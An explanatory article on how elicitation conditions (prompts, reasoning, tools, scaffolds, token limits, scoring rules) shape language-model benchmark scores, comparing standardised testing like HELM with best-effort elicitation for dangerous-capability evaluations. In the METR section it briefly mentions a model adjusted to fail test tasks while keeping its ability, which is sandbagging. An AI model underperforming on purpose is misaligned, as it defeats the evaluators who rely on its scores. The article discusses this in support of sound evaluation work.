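# Elicitation modes in the evaluation of language models

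## What an elicitation mode is

An elicitation mode is the full set of conditions under which a language model is tested. These include the wording of the questions, whether the model can reason in writing before answering, which tools it has, and how much text it can produce. The term comes from elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do. The public usually sees a test result as a single number, such as 93% on a mathematics test. That number depends on the mode as well as the model, and the same model can pass a task in one mode and fail it in another.

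### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The network takes text split into word fragments known as tokens and returns a probability for every possible next token. A separate program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of its turn or reaches a preset limit. The answer is the text generated by then.

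Training therefore determines only part of a model's output. Someone still has to supply the starting text, choose a rule for picking tokens (a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one), set the length limit and decide what to do with the resulting text. Asking a bare question still involves these choices, and the question itself may be unclear. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the example of the request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", where even a person may not know what the table should contain.

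Testers ask the same question in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how four software libraries, each with its own prompt, run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One library prompts the model to think step by step and sets the temperature to 0, while another prompts it for only the letter of the final answer and sets the temperature to 1. An evaluator who compares two models on their default settings may also be testing them in different modes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that does not set the effort level (how deeply the model thinks before answering) runs at medium effort on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high effort on Claude Fable 5.2.

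### From GPT-3 to written reasoning

Before GPT-3, researchers mostly tested a language model by training it further on each task, typically with thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed only the input text. GPT-3 received an instruction with no worked examples in the zero-shot condition, one example in the one-shot condition, and as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100, in the few-shot condition. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The gap was far wider on an artificial puzzle that required GPT-3 to recover a word with stray characters inserted between its letters. Its accuracy there was 8.26% zero-shot, 45.4% one-shot and 67.2% few-shot.

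Brown and colleagues treated the conditions as different problem settings and did not choose one result as GPT-3's score. They thought one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, gave the fairest comparison with people, but they called zero-shot "unfairly hard" in some cases and highlighted the few-shot results. They left open whether the examples taught GPT-3 a new task or helped it recognise one from its training.

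Two years later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the content of the examples mattered as much as their number. It tested several models with prompts containing eight example school mathematics problems. The standard prompt gave each question and its final answer. The chain-of-thought prompt also gave the working (Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), and the models then wrote out their own working before answering. On GSM8K, a set of such word problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%, a later version of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%, and OpenAI's Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%. These scores roughly tripled with the same weights and the same questions. Small models gained nothing, and the 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9%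 to 4.1%.

Wei and colleagues also tested why it worked. Scores stayed near the standard level when the models wrote a row of dots before the answer, which added text but no content, and when they wrote the working after the answer. So the gain came from writing the intermediate results before the answer. This fits how the models generate text, since each new token depends on all the text before it, and a model can use a subtotal it has written down in the next step.

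Developers now train models to reason in writing without any prompting, and in some cases users outside the company cannot turn this off. Anthropic's interface returns an error if a user tries to disable thinking on Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI rejects requests that set the reasoning effort of GPT-6.2 Astra to "none". The answer-only mode that served as the baseline in 2022 is no longer available for these models.

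### The parts of a mode

Researchers have studied the prompt longer than any other part of the elicitation mode. Older models could be very sensitive to it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Reasoning models seem much less sensitive, at least on clear multiple-choice questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: a plain question, a long expert persona with a prescribed method, and an order to reply with one letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and no model's scores differed significantly between prompts. But in *Brittlebench* (2026), changes that kept the meaning of the input cut average scores by up to about 21%, and typing errors alone lowered Claude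 Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by roughly 2%. The two results may be compatible, because Ku changed the instructions and left the questions intact, whereas typing errors damage the text the model has to read.

A mode also includes the required form of the answer and the rule for scoring it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solve the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K once, then scored the saved output with three automatic rules for finding the answer. The same output scored 90.37% when the rule took the last number in the text, 87.87% when it took the number after a set marker, and 54.59% when a looser rule searched for typical phrases. The required form can also hide what a model knows. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) defines an "inarticulate gap" as the amount by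 which a model's accuracy on grammar is higher when researchers measure it directly than when the model has to state its judgement in a chat. Across the 101 languages compared, the gap appears mainly in those with plenty of training text.

Written reasoning can now be set to several levels. The Claude Fable 5.2 interface has five effort levels, and OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every value. Ku could still switch reasoning off in two older models. Without it, GPT-5's score on the 1,037 questions fell from 98.8% to 95.5%, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 97.9% to 95.4%. Nearly all of Opus 4's loss was in logical reasoning, and its reading comprehension barely changed. These drops are much smaller than those of 2022, partly because the models were already so close to full marks that reasoning could add little.

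Tools and scaffolds change the kind of task a model faces. A model without tools that is asked to fix a bug in a large program has to propose a fix from whatever code the user pasted in. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when it stops. Inside one, the same model can open files, run the tests, read the error and try again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the scaffold, which the paper calls a harness. It divides H into six parts: what the model observes, what stays in its context, the control loop, the actions it can take, the stored state, and the checks on its work. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching only the scaffold changed one model's reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1.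 The mode also includes the computing resources available for the task. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six allocations of these resources, because a brief spike in memory use can shut down a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write on a task. Verma varied one such limit, the maximum length of an answer, and kept everything else the same. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 8-token cap cut off every answer. Reasoning makes answers more likely to be cut off because it counts towards the limit. In a separate run with Qwen3-8B's thinking mode on and a cap of 256 tokens, the model used the whole cap for reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start working with its reasoning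 models.

Compute can also go into repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a task one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Someone or something still has to recognise the correct attempt. A high average can also hide that the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, in which case retrying gains nothing. Ku's models came close to this. When Ku took the majority answer out of five, none of the leading models gained as much as 2 points, because they tended to give the same wrong answer every time on the questions they missed.

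Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, such as a few hundred past exam questions with their answers. It is a borderline case in this list because it changes the weights, which strictly speaking produces a different model. Evaluators often count it as part of the mode anyway, because anyone who has the weights can do it.

The access level is what an evaluator can reach: the public product, the developer interface, a version without safeguards, fine-tuning, or the weights. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, for example, have the same capabilities, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, and safety classifiers can make Fable 5.2 decline some requests. Results can also depend on which company runs the model. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, on Amazon's Bedrock service through an intermediary,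 the effort setting did not get through correctly, and all three effort levels performed the same. A tester who had asked for high effort there would have reported the wrong mode.

The last element is the person working with the model. A chemist who notices a wrong step and asks the model to correct it will get further than a novice who accepts the first reply. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies this to malicious users, who differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can pay for. A test in which the model works alone leaves out these differences.

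Published studies often don't state the mode. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off. They argue that a capability claim without its conditions is a claim about a test configuration. They also calculate how small handicaps compound. If nine parts of a setup each preserve 95% of a model's performance, the model keeps 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of it. This calculation assumes the parts act independently. In practice, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, the parts interact, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

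### Scores as a function of the mode

Let S(m, e) be the score of model m in elicitation mode e on a fixed set of tasks. In Verma's experiment, S(Qwen3-8B, 8-token cap) = 0.08% and S(Qwen3-8B, 1,024-token cap) = 93.18%. The statement "model m scores 93%" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the mode.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in the mode tested and its score in the best mode available. If E is the set of available modes, then

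G(m, e) = max over e′ in E of S(m, e′) − S(m, e).

The gap is never negative, and it is zero when the tester has already used the best mode in E. Its size depends on which modes are in E, and nobody can try every mode, so a measured gap is normally a lower bound. Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-3's score on GSM8K 31.3 points above its standard score. When they added a calculator to the working, the score rose to 49.6% and the gap to 34.0 points. Chance can also make the estimate too high. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one gpt-oss model and got scores between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond. With only 198 questions, these differences were within the noise, so a gap calculated from the 80% score would partly reflect chance.

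There are four main views on which mode should count, and each implies a different way of reporting S. Some people would report the value at one agreed mode, e₀, the same for every model. Others favour the strongest mode and would report the maximum over E. Those who care about real use would report an average, weighting each mode e by its share of that use, p(e). Others think no single number is enough and would report the whole function.

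These four ways of reporting results can rank two models differently. Wei and colleagues tested Google's LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, once with answer-only examples and once with examples that showed the working. The table reports those results in all four ways, taking answer-only as the agreed mode and assuming, for illustration, that real use is split equally between the two modes.

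| What to report | Formula | LaMDA 137B | GPT-3 175B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agreed mode | S(m, e₀) | 25.5 | 24.8 |
| Strongest mode | max S(m, e) | 25.5 | 35.8 |
| Average over real use | Σ p(e) S(m, e) | 23.05 | 30.3 |
| Whole function | S(m, e) for every e | 25.5 answer only, 20.6 with working | 24.8 answer only, 35.8 with working |

The two models score almost the same in the agreed mode, but GPT-3 leads by more than 10 points when judged by its best score. Only the bottom row shows that writing out the working raised GPT-3's score and lowered LaMDA's.

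Evaluators currently report results from different settings in more than one way. For its index of model capabilities, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 tasks modelled on production work, lists the same model at two effort levels as separate entries, for 27 configurations in all. These entries show only a small part of how a model's score varies with its settings.

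### Two ways a mode can mislead

A mode can hide an ability that the model has. Verma's 8-token cap is a crude example and easy to catch, because a tester can count the answers that hit the limit. A poor prompt gives a tester no such sign. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried their best to write a chain-of-thought prompt for it and failed, and then a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If the third had not tried, the paper might have reported that the model could not do the task. A failure shows that one mode did not work, and a lack of ability becomes the likely explanation only after many failures in well-chosen modes.

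The opposite error is to credit the model with work that its surroundings did. An agent with web access may find a page that reproduces the test questions, as Epoch AI warns. A developer can arrange for a second model to take over whenever Claude Fable 5.2 declines a request, and a careless tester would then record the second model's answers as Fable's. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the calculator's contribution can be measured. The calculator was a short program that recomputed every equation the model had written and carried the corrected results forward. On MAWPS, a set of mostly simple arithmetic problems, it raised the score of UL2 20B, a small Google model, from 19.1% to 42.7%, so more than half of the final score came from the calculator. It raised PaLM 540B's score only from 93.3% to 93.5%.

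## The case for testing every model in the same mode

If an evaluator tests two models in different modes, the difference between their scores may come from the models, the modes or both. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions exactly. Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with a plain prompt and 78.8% with a prompt that an optimisation program had tuned for it. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, has 81.7% on a public leaderboard that used a standard prompt. The two models look almost equal only when GPT-4o's score is compared with the one Qwen3 4B got with its tuned prompt.

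For two models m₁ and m₂ in modes e₁ and e₂, the gap between the published scores splits into two parts:

S(m₁, e₁) − S(m₂, e₂) = [S(m₁, e₁) − S(m₂, e₁)] + [S(m₂, e₁) − S(m₂, e₂)].

The left bracket is the gap between the models in a shared mode, and the right bracket is the effect of the change of mode on m₂'s score. If we treat the plain prompt as equivalent to the leaderboard's, the 2.9-point gap between GPT-4o and Qwen3 4B is 16.3 − 13.4. A reader who sees only the two published scores can't work out those two terms. The whole argument for testing both models in the same mode is that it makes the right bracket zero. The shared mode doesn't have to be the best one for either model, but other people have to be able to repeat it.

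### How HELM fixes the mode

The best-known attempt to test every model in the same mode is HELM, a test framework that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in 2022. Until then, developers mostly chose their own tests. Google's T5 and Anthropic's Anthropic-LM, for example, had not been evaluated on any of the same datasets, according to *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022). HELM ran 30 models on 16 core sets of tasks and covered 96.0% of the possible pairs of model and task, up from 17.9% before. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they were evaluating the language model, "not a scenario-specific system", and that evaluators should therefore control how they adapt a model to a task.

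*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind HELM, lists the settings for each task, which are the same for every model. A prompt on anatomy opens with a line stating that multiple-choice questions follow, then gives up to five solved questions and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". The same solved questions come before every test question. HELM sets the temperature to 0 and lets the model produce one token, which should be the letter of an option. For TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the limit is five tokens and the answer ends at the first line break. For news summaries, the limit is 128 tokens and the temperature is 0.3.

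The solved questions are chosen partly by chance, so HELM repeats each test with three different sets of them and averages the scores. For 24 of the 28 models in this comparison, the median difference between the best and worst set was below 3 points. Scores varied much more on some tasks. On one version of NaturalQuestions, in which the model answers from a passage, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

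Bommasani and colleagues kept HELM's prompts simple on purpose, because they wanted developers to build models that work without "model-specific incantations", and they treated a prompt as something an ordinary user might type. *OLMES* (2024) notes that HELM gave models no solved examples for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending to a passage, while one leaderboard gave them ten. *OLMES* itself prescribes five hand-picked examples for every task, with the correct answers spread across the letters so that "A" is not the answer to four of the five.

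Requiring a single mode can also exclude models that don't support it. In *HELM Arabic*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) tested models on seven Arabic benchmarks without solved examples. They switched thinking off where they could and excluded any model that didn't allow this. Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra could be included under that rule. HELM itself went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, though anyone can still install and run it (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*).

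### Comparing models and comparing systems

To hold everything except the model constant, an evaluator has to decide what counts as part of the model. This is easy for a quiz but harder for an agent, because a developer may have built the scaffold around one particular model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, ask evaluators to declare a candidate boundary and a condition policy before they publish a score. The candidate boundary defines which components are part of what is being compared. The condition policy specifies whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed or varies according to a plan.

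Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If both ran in one scaffold with the same memory, tools and budget, the 4-point gap supports a claim about the models in that scaffold. If each developer used its own scaffold, the gap supports a claim about two complete systems, and the winning system might contain the weaker model. Zhu and colleagues compare this with motor racing. A test bench can compare two engines under the same load, while a lap time measures the whole car and team. Both measurements are useful, but a faster lap doesn't prove that the engine is better, because the result depends on the car, driver, tyres and strategy too.

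A separate ranking of complete systems can give developers credit for better planning or memory, which answers the complaint that a standard scaffold gives them none. Zhu and colleagues also consider using commercial agents as the standard scaffold, since those are what customers buy. They object that a company may have designed such an agent around its own model, so testing a rival's model in it would partly measure how well the two fit together.

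Evaluators cannot always test models under identical conditions. In OpenAI's strict tool format, developers must mark every property of a tool as required, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of the common standard for describing tools, so one tool may need two descriptions. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask for conditions that are either fixed or "semantically matched", meaning that they do the same job even if the text differs. They also want evaluators to log refusals by a hosting service's content filter separately. If the filter blocks a question before the model receives it, the blank answer is not evidence about the model's ability.

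They concede that a standard scaffold isn't neutral and may suit some families of models better than others. Using a shared mode removes the difference between modes, but the gap between two models may still depend on which mode they share. In Wei and colleagues' algebra results, LaMDA and GPT-3 were level with answer-only examples and 15 points apart with written working. How much this matters in practice depends on how often ordinary changes to a test reorder the models, which researchers have measured many times for prompts and answer formats.

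### Four ways to score one question

HELM's anatomy test includes a question about which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, and the last is correct. An evaluator can score a model's answer in several ways:

- Separate scoring puts each option after the question in turn and picks the option aᵢ with the highest probability, P(aᵢ | question).
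- Calibrated scoring divides that number by the probability of the option on its own, P(aᵢ), because a model gives common words a high probability almost anywhere.
- Joint scoring shows all the options with letters and reads the letter that the model produces.
- Free-text grading lets the model answer in its own words, and a person or another model compares the answer with the correct one.

A model with the same knowledge can be marked right or wrong depending on how it is tested and graded. In an invented example, the model gives "tolerance" a probability of 0.03 after the question and "homeostasis" 0.02, so separate scoring picks "tolerance" and marks the model wrong. Without the question, the two words have probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.00001. Calibrated scoring divides the first pair of probabilities by the second, which gives ratios of 50 and 2,000, so it picks "homeostasis" and marks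 the model right. If the model instead sees the lettered options and writes "The term is homeostasis", a program that accepts only a letter marks this wrong, but a human grader marks it right.

The choice of mode can change a model's score by nearly 50 percentage points. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reports that OPT, a 175-billion-parameter open model from Meta, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag with separate scoring, 54.8% with calibrated scoring and 30.2% with joint scoring. Guessing would give 25%. All six models in this comparison did best with separate scoring and worst with joint scoring. That makes sense for HellaSwag, since its questions are unfinished passages and language models are trained to continue text.

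A shared scoring rule can also fail to measure what some models know. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, scored 34 models on six benchmarks by taking the most probable token as the answer. Six of the models scored almost the same as one another on every benchmark, averaging 24%. Always choosing the same option would produce this pattern, so the scores probably measure very little of what the models knew. One of the six was Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407. The developer's instruction-tuned version of that model averaged 63%.

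### How much the prompt changes the ranking

Some of the reported effect of prompts comes from these scoring rules. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied in wording and in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. They scored the answers with the usual automatic methods and then had a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when they scored by answer probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and half a point with Gemini as the grader.

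The rankings became steadier too. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two prompts put the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders have nothing to do with each other. For K models whose ranks differ by d between the two prompts,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)).

For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation (ρ) between templates rose from 0.30 with probability scoring to 0.92 with a model as grader. With only four models, a single swap between neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a carefully written program that recognised equivalent formulas did about as well as the model grader (0.959 against 0.965). So the quality of the scoring rule seems to matter more than whether a program or a model applies it.

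This is good evidence that older studies exaggerated the effect of prompts, but some effect remains. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, but on GPQA-Diamond only 52% did. A model's average can stay steady while its answers to individual questions change, because gains and losses cancel out.

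A model grader has its own prompt, and its verdicts may depend on the wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers need to measure this dependence before they assume a model grader can replace fixed rules without drawbacks. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o mini as the grader and got nearly the same correlation, but that result covers only a change of grading model, not a change in the grader's instructions.

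Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 questions. Scores fell significantly on the paraphrased questions, but the ranking of the models stayed relatively stable. This supports using a shared mode to compare models, even where it overestimates how well they will do on questions worded differently. However, the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and rewording is less likely to change the order of models that far apart than of models with similar scores.

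Aali and colleagues looked at closer contests and at larger changes of prompt. They tested six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B) on seven benchmarks, four of them medical, with five prompting methods:

- HELM's usual prompt, with no solved examples and no request for reasoning
- the same instruction in the template of DSPy, a tool for building prompts
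- the DSPy template with a request to reason step by step
- BFRS, a program that tries random sets of up to three solved examples
- MIPROv2, a program that searches for both examples and a better instruction.

BFRS and MIPROv2 chose their prompts on practice questions, without access to the test questions. HELM scored all the outputs the same way. When Aali and colleagues took the best method for each model, scores rose by an average of 6 percentage points over HELM's prompt, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows some of the closest pairs.

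| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Each model's best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1 / 76.3 | 78.4 / 80.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0 / 81.1 | 84.2 / 90.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 / 21.0 | 34.7 / 35.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.6 / 57.0 | 68.4 / 64.1 |

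Some of these changes in ranking are uncertain. The margins of error on MMLU-Pro are about 3 points either way, so chance could explain the swap at the top. Choosing the best of several results on the test questions also favours lucky ones. But GPT-4o's lead on GSM8K with the better prompts is much larger than the margins of error, and so is the 13-point deficit that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up on MedCalc-Bench.

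Almost all of the gain came from asking the models to reason. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the DSPy template, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the two search programs. Of the six models Aali and colleagues tested, o3 Mini gained the least, 2.3 points, and was the only one run in a reasoning mode. It could probably reason before answering even under HELM's prompt, while the other five had to answer at once. If so, the models were tested in different modes even though they shared a prompt, and o3 Mini's large lead on MedCalc-Bench was partly due to its being able to reason when the others could not.

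In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) ran a similar test on newer open models. They tested seven models from the Gemma 4, Phi-4 and Qwen3 families on four benchmarks, using three prompting strategies: a direct question, a request to reason, and a request to reason accompanied by solved examples. Each of the 84 combinations used 238 questions, a temperature of 0 and the same length limits for every model. They then combined the four benchmark results into one weighted score.

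Prompting changed the overall order of the models very little, though Manik and Wang stress that it did change. The rank correlation between the direct question and the request to reason was 0.964, which for seven models means that one pair of neighbours, the top two, traded places. Gemma-4-26B-A4B led with the direct question, and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B led with either of the other strategies. The larger model's score fell from 0.776 to 0.699 when the prompt included reasoning and solved examples, while the smaller one's stayed between 0.742 and 0.758. Rankings on the two mathematics benchmarks moved more than the overall ranking.

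Answer formats lowered scores more than prompting strategies did. With the direct question, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning scored 4.2% on GSM8K, but it scored 45.4% when Manik and Wang searched its full output for a likely answer. Nearly all of its responses lacked a final answer that the program could extract, which Manik and Wang describe as a failure to follow the required format. The shared limit of 512 tokens may be a simpler explanation, since the responses averaged about 2,000 characters, roughly what 512 tokens can hold. In that case the limit cut the model off mid-reasoning, as Verma's caps did to Qwen3-8B.

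The instructions for multiple-choice questions had a similar problem. Even the prompts that asked for reasoning told the models to output only the answer. In a follow-up on 500 ARC-Challenge questions, Manik and Wang allowed up to four short steps of reasoning and a clearly marked final line. The average accuracy of four models rose from 57.9% to 89.3%.

They also found an error that affected every model because the test was standardised. In their copy of TruthfulQA, the correct answer to all 500 questions was option A. Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 99.6% and 100% on it. After they shuffled the options, it scored between 0.6% and 10%, well below the 23.8% that a model would get by always answering A. The original comparison had used the same questions, prompts and limits for every model, but it still ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first because the model tended to choose A.

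### When one prompt suits one model

The main objection to testing every model in the same mode is that the choice of mode can decide which model scores best. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reports that on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, five of six models did best with calibrated scoring and worst with joint scoring. The sixth, Anthropic-LM, did best with joint scoring.

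| Scoring method | OPT | Anthropic-LM | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | 58.6 | 55.8 | OPT leads by 2.8 |
| Separate | 44.6 | 44.4 | OPT leads by 0.2 |
| Joint | 30.9 | 69.6 | Anthropic-LM leads by 38.7 |
| Best method for each model | 58.6 | 69.6 | Anthropic-LM leads by 11.0 |

Each of the first three rows is a properly controlled comparison, and an evaluator who had run only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it. HELM concludes that the case raises basic questions about when standardisation is fair. It reports the same problem with prompt wording: with one variant, Anthropic-LM scored 67.3% on NaturalQuestions, while the score of the open model BLOOM fell from around 60% to 8.5%. HELM also acknowledges testing T0++ with five solved examples, although that model's developers had designed it to work with none.

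One reply is to test every model on many prompts and report the average and the spread. This needn't take much more computation. HELM runs every question with each of its three sets of solved examples. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) finds that drawing one set at random for each question instead can save more than half of the computation without making the results less reliable.

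Evaluators still have to choose which prompts to average. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.1% to 29.1% if we average all five of Aali and colleagues' methods. If we average only the three that include reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads by 0.3 points. Averaging works well for arbitrary differences in wording, where there is no reason to prefer one version over another. But it doesn't resolve whether a test should let models reason, and that choice had a much larger effect than wording did in this experiment.

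The other reply is to give every model the same tuning effort. The evaluator fixes a tuning procedure A and a budget b, uses A to find a prompt for each model, and reports S(m, A(m, b)). The prompts differ, but every model has had the same chance to get a good one. Aali and colleagues show that this is practical. They ran 16 trials of BFRS and 13 of MIPROv2 per model and benchmark, and the most expensive run cost less than $10.

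The same tuning effort didn't help every model, though. On MMLU-Pro, MIPROv2 raised Qwen3 4B from 44.9% to 68.6% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B from 64.7% to 56.5%. It had only 35 practice questions for choosing examples and another 35 for comparing prompts, so it may simply have picked a bad prompt for Llama. An evaluator can guard against this by using more practice questions and keeping the original prompt as a candidate. It is harder to know whether a tuning program suits some models better than others, so the original objection applies to tuning programs too. By Zhu and colleagues' definitions, tuning prompts separately also means that the test compares systems of a model and its prompt.

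Developers could supply the prompts themselves, and HELM's designers asked them to state how evaluators should test their models. But a developer can spend months on prompts for its own model, while an outside evaluator may have only an afternoon for each competing model. Aali and colleagues expect results like theirs to tempt people to tune prompts for leaderboards, and they suggest that leaderboards publish how much searching went into each prompt.

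## The case for testing in the strongest mode available

If evaluators only want to know which of two models is better, a mode that holds both back equally does little harm. But if they want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a low score with a plain prompt is little reassurance, because anyone who wants the weapon can try other prompts, add tools or wait for better methods. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, therefore wants such tests to use the best mode evaluators can find (METR, 2024), and AISI agrees.

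METR's elicitation guidelines give several reasons for testing in the strongest mode available. Someone may steal a model's weights, or download them if the developer publishes them, and then fine-tune the model. Even if the weights are secure, a popular model has many users trying different approaches, and it is hard to predict what the cleverest of them will find. Outside evaluators may also suspect that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do when the evaluators are trying to elicit that ability.

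Elicitation methods also keep improving after a model's release. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. This range is in line with a 2023 estimate by Davidson and others of the gains from post-training enhancements, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained written reasoning, one of the main techniques of the time, into the models.

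Evaluators can test each model in its strongest mode and still standardise part of the evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators grade them. Grading should be the same for every model, but whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose of the test.

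### A best-effort procedure

METR's procedure divides tasks into a development set, which evaluators can study freely, and a test set, which they don't touch until the end. METR asks that the model have at least some fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools, along with written reasoning, a command line and a way to handle tasks too long for its context. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, evaluators should use the one that performs best.

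AISI has a similar checklist. It has researchers establish a baseline and run a pilot study first, then try the prompting techniques that might help. They can also have the model write several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another. AISI's researchers report which techniques failed as well as which worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

The next step is to run the model on the development set and find out why it failed. METR sorts the failures into three kinds:

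- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a small fix removes them on almost any task. For example, a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggles to use information from earlier in the task.
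- Tradeoffs have an easy fix on one task that may cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could lead to mistakes elsewhere.

It isn't always obvious whether a failure is spurious or a real limitation. METR suggests that a bad habit is spurious if it keeps recurring in the same direction and an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it. Always assuming that a human will do part of the work is spurious by this test, whereas sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how many tokens an approach will take is a real limitation.

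Evaluators fix what they can by changing the prompts, improving the scaffold or training the model further, then rerun the development set. They stop when no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important causes.

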